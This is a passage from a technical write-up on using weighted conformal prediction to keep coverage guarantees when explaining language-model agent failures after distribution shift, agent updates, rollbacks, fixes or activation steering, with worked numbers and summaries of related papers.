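Sometimes the distribution of new cases, $Q$, differs from the distribution of calibration cases, $P$, in a known way. Each case then gets a weight equal to its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under $Q$ divided by its probability under $P$. The weighted threshold works as it does for gradual drift, except that the weights come from $P$ and $Q$ instead of the user's guess about which cases are relevant.

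These weights restore coverage by correcting the rank argument. When the distributions differ, the $n+1$ cases are no longer equally likely to be the new one, and each case's probability is proportional to its weight. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ for any number of calibration cases if the cases are independent and the weights are exact.

In the earlier example, suppose heating tasks rise from 10% to 50% of failures. The old threshold of 0.70 then covers only 76.7% of the right answers. Weights of 5 for heating tasks and 5/9 for common tasks raise the threshold to 0.80, which restores overall coverage to 90% but covers only 80% on heating tasks. Separate thresholds for the two task types would need no correction, because they give 90% coverage in each group whatever the mix.

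Weighting also reduces the effective size of the calibration set, to roughly $n/\mathbb E_P[w^2]$ if the weights average 1 under $P$. Here $\mathbb E_P[w^2]$ is about 2.8, so 100 weighted calibration trajectories are about as informative as 36 unweighted ones.

Weights can't help with tasks that never occurred in calibration, because the likelihood ratio for those tasks is infinite. Suppose 5% of new tasks are of an entirely new kind and the rest are covered 90% of the time. Coverage on the new kind could be zero, which would lower overall coverage to 85.5%. Unlike with a rare task, collecting more old data can't show how the scorer behaves on the new kind. Podolinsky and colleagues measured a drop on unseen tasks, which shows that the risk is real.

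If the system can recognise a new kind of task, the safe choice is to return every candidate until annotators have labelled enough examples. The p-value test that Kaur and colleagues build on could help the system recognise new kinds of task, although a trajectory that passes can still differ in ways the test's score doesn't capture.

### Correcting for an updated agent

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the agent's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. If only the agent changes, the environment's part cancels in the likelihood ratio. This leaves

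$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)},$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $h_t$ is the history before it, and $\pi$ gives an agent's probability for that action. Anyone who can run both language models can calculate these probabilities.

But small differences between the agents multiply over a trajectory. If the new agent is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each action in a 50-step trajectory, the weight is $1.1^{50}\approx117$. Suppose one of 99 calibration trajectories has this weight and the other 98 have a weight of 1. The usual estimate of the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is then $215^2/(117^2+98)$, or about 3.4.

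A new trajectory with a large weight causes a different problem. If its weight is 117 and each of the 99 calibration trajectories has weight 1, the new trajectory has 54% of the total weight. The calibration trajectories' combined share then can't reach 90%, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every step. A useful set would require more than 1,050 calibration trajectories of weight 1.

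Some updates are less damaging, because ratios above 1 at some steps partly cancel ratios below 1 at others. The table assumes that the old agent chose between two actions with equal probability at every step, and gives the effective sample size of 1,000 calibration trajectories, computed as $n/\mathbb E_P[w^2]$.

| New agent's probabilities | Ratio at each step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
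|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 1.1 or 0.9 | 905 | 608 |
| 60% and 40% | 1.2 or 0.8 | 676 | 141 |
| 75% and 25% | 1.5 or 0.5 | 107 | below 1 |
| 90% and 10% | 1.8 or 0.2 | 7 | below 1 |

A value below 1 means that a few trajectories would have nearly all the weight. A language-model agent's step may also contain dozens of tokens, each with its own ratio, so even an update that mostly rephrases the agent's reasoning could make the weights useless.

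### Conformal off-policy prediction

Statisticians face the same problem when they use records of an old policy (a rule for choosing actions) to predict how well a new one will do. In medicine, for example, the records might come from doctors who prescribed differently from the rule under study. The prediction set here is an interval for the outcome, not an explanation.

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2023) begins with the case of a single decision. If we draw an action from the new policy for each record and keep only the records where it matches the action taken, the kept records don't have the new policy's mix of actions. For example, if the old policy chose treatment A 80% of the time and the new one chooses A and B equally often, 80% of the kept records still have treatment A.

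The method draws actions from a third policy, whose probabilities are proportional to the new policy's divided by the old policy's. In this example, the third policy chooses A 20% of the time and B 80%, so the matches are half A and half B, and the method keeps 32% of the records. Further weights correct for differences between patients in the chance of a match. Coverage holds for any sample size if the old policy's probabilities are known, but is proved only in the limit of large samples if they are estimated.

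In a simulation with 500 calibration cases, the method kept its coverage where two simpler methods failed. The matching method failed when the new policy was random, and a method that weights outcomes directly failed when its model of the outcomes was wrong.

The ratios multiply again over long sequences. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, avoid most of the multiplication by adding up the observed rewards for only $k$ steps and drawing the remaining return from a learned model. The weight then contains $k$ action ratios instead of one for every step, along with a ratio for how often each starting state occurs. If each action ratio is 1.1, the product over five steps is 1.6, compared with 117 over 50 steps.

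This replaces one error with another. As the number of calibration cases grows, coverage is at least

$$1-\alpha-\tfrac12 E_w-\sqrt{2L\gamma^k D},$$

where $E_w$ is the average error in the estimated weights, $D$ is the expected error of the learned return model, $L$ is an upper limit on the density of returns, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which each later reward counts for less. A larger $k$ relies less on the model but makes the weights harder to estimate. With $\gamma=0.8$, going from one step to five reduces the model term by 36%.

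Gan and colleagues tested $k$ from 1 to 5 on two simulated problems with trajectories of 30 steps. Coverage stayed near the 90% target with and without a change of policy, while intervals taken directly from the learned model had coverage below the target. But the policy changes were mild. In one problem, two probabilities moved from 0.4 to 0.5 and from 0.8 to 0.7. The results are encouraging for small updates but provide little evidence about replacing one language model with another.

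### Why an update can change the right explanation

Gan and colleagues avoid the standard weighted threshold partly because they know only the starting state when they make a prediction. But someone explaining a finished trajectory has the whole transcript, so they can calculate the trajectory's weight.

But these weights are valid only if the same transcript has the same right answer under both agents, which is false for some explanations. A better agent can recover from more mistakes, so the decisive error in the same transcript may come later. The step rewards that Kaur and colleagues use also depend on the agent, because they are averages over its own continuations. After an update, both the calibration rewards and the labels would have to come from the new agent.

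Recalibrating from scratch would avoid these problems, but it requires new labels. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) introduces SOAP, which scores steps by comparing them with failures that have no step labels. Developers could refresh such a scorer after every agent update without annotators, but they would still need labelled failures from the new agent to set a threshold with guaranteed coverage.

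Experiments are needed to show how often an update requires new labels. Researchers could calibrate a threshold on one version of an agent, then label 200 further failures from that version and 200 from the next, using the same pool of tasks. A drop in coverage from 90% to 80% would be nearly three standard errors. Labeling took 27 minutes per failure in Who&When, and at that rate the 400 test labels would take about 180 hours. To check whether the right answers had changed, the researchers could let the new agent continue from just after each decisive error in the old transcripts and count how often it recovers.

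### After a rollback

After a rollback, the second attempt differs from the attempts in the calibration set, because the agent has seen its first attempt and the task is one it has already failed. If the second attempt also fails, the original threshold does not guarantee coverage of its decisive error.

Recalibration would restore the guarantee if it included the whole procedure. Researchers would take calibration failures, explain them, roll back and retry exactly as the deployed system does, and label the decisive errors in the retries that failed. If 30% of retries fail, which is close to what Feng and colleagues found, 100 first failures would lead to about 30 second failures and, if the rate stays the same, about nine third failures, which is just enough for a 90% target. The labeled second failures would also show how far the original threshold falls short.

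Coverage at each restart point may not carry over to the restart point the system chooses. Suppose a system predicts the result of restarting from each of five steps, and each of the five prediction sets has 90% coverage. If the system always restarts from the same step, the set for that step misses the true result 10% of the time. But if it picks the step whose set looks best, it will tend to pick sets that overstate how well the restart will go. In the worst case, the five sets miss on different trajectories and the system always picks the one that misses, so the chosen set is wrong 50% of the time.

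Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, address this problem for single decisions. They require the prediction sets to cover the outcome of the action chosen using those sets, which they call policy-coupled coverage. This requirement is circular, because changing the threshold can change the action and therefore the outcome. Their method removes this circularity in three stages, each with separate data.

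1. Fit a model of the outcomes for each action.
2. Use the model to choose a decision rule, and fix it.
3. Calibrate sets that all lead to the actions the rule has already fixed, using only past cases in which the action taken was the one the rule would choose.

Each remaining case gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability that the old policy chose that action. Zheng and Jin prove coverage for any sample size when the cases are independent and these probabilities are known. In simulations and an email-marketing experiment, the method kept its coverage and led to better decisions than existing approaches.

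To use this for rollbacks, a system would first have to restart from randomly chosen steps and record the results. With five equally likely restart points, about one restart in five would match the rule, so nine matches would take about 45 restarts. The guarantee would cover the outcome of a single restart, and a second rollback would be a new decision with its own history.

### After a fix or steering

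Developers can also reduce coverage by acting on good explanations. Suppose an agent has 100 equally common recurring faults, and the prediction sets contain the decisive error for 90 of them. The developers use the explanations to fix those 90. The remaining failures all come from the ten faults that the sets missed, so if the scores for those faults stay the same, the old threshold has zero coverage. Real developers would fix some faults by other means and miss others, but coverage would still fall. Developers therefore need to recalibrate on failures that occur after the fixes, even if the language model is unchanged.

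Steering along a success direction affects the explanation more directly. For a linear probe with weights $W$, adding $cW$ to the activations raises the probe's raw score by $c\lVert W\rVert^2$, whether or not the agent does any better. The probe can therefore label a steered agent successful just because of the steering. Kaur and colleagues' steering direction is not necessarily $W$, but it may point roughly the same way.

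A guarantee for a probe on the steered agent would need calibration steps from that agent, steered with the same direction, strength and timing. The continuations that determine the step rewards would have to follow the same steering rule. If the system steers only when the probe signals failure, the calibration runs should also be steered only then.

A randomised experiment could measure how much steering the agent harms the probe's calibration. Researchers would calibrate the probe's output on unsteered attempts, then steer a random half of new attempts and label the steps in both halves by the same external standard, such as a planner's distance to the goal. If the probe's rate of false "success" labels rose only in the steered half, the old calibration would no longer be valid for the steered agent.
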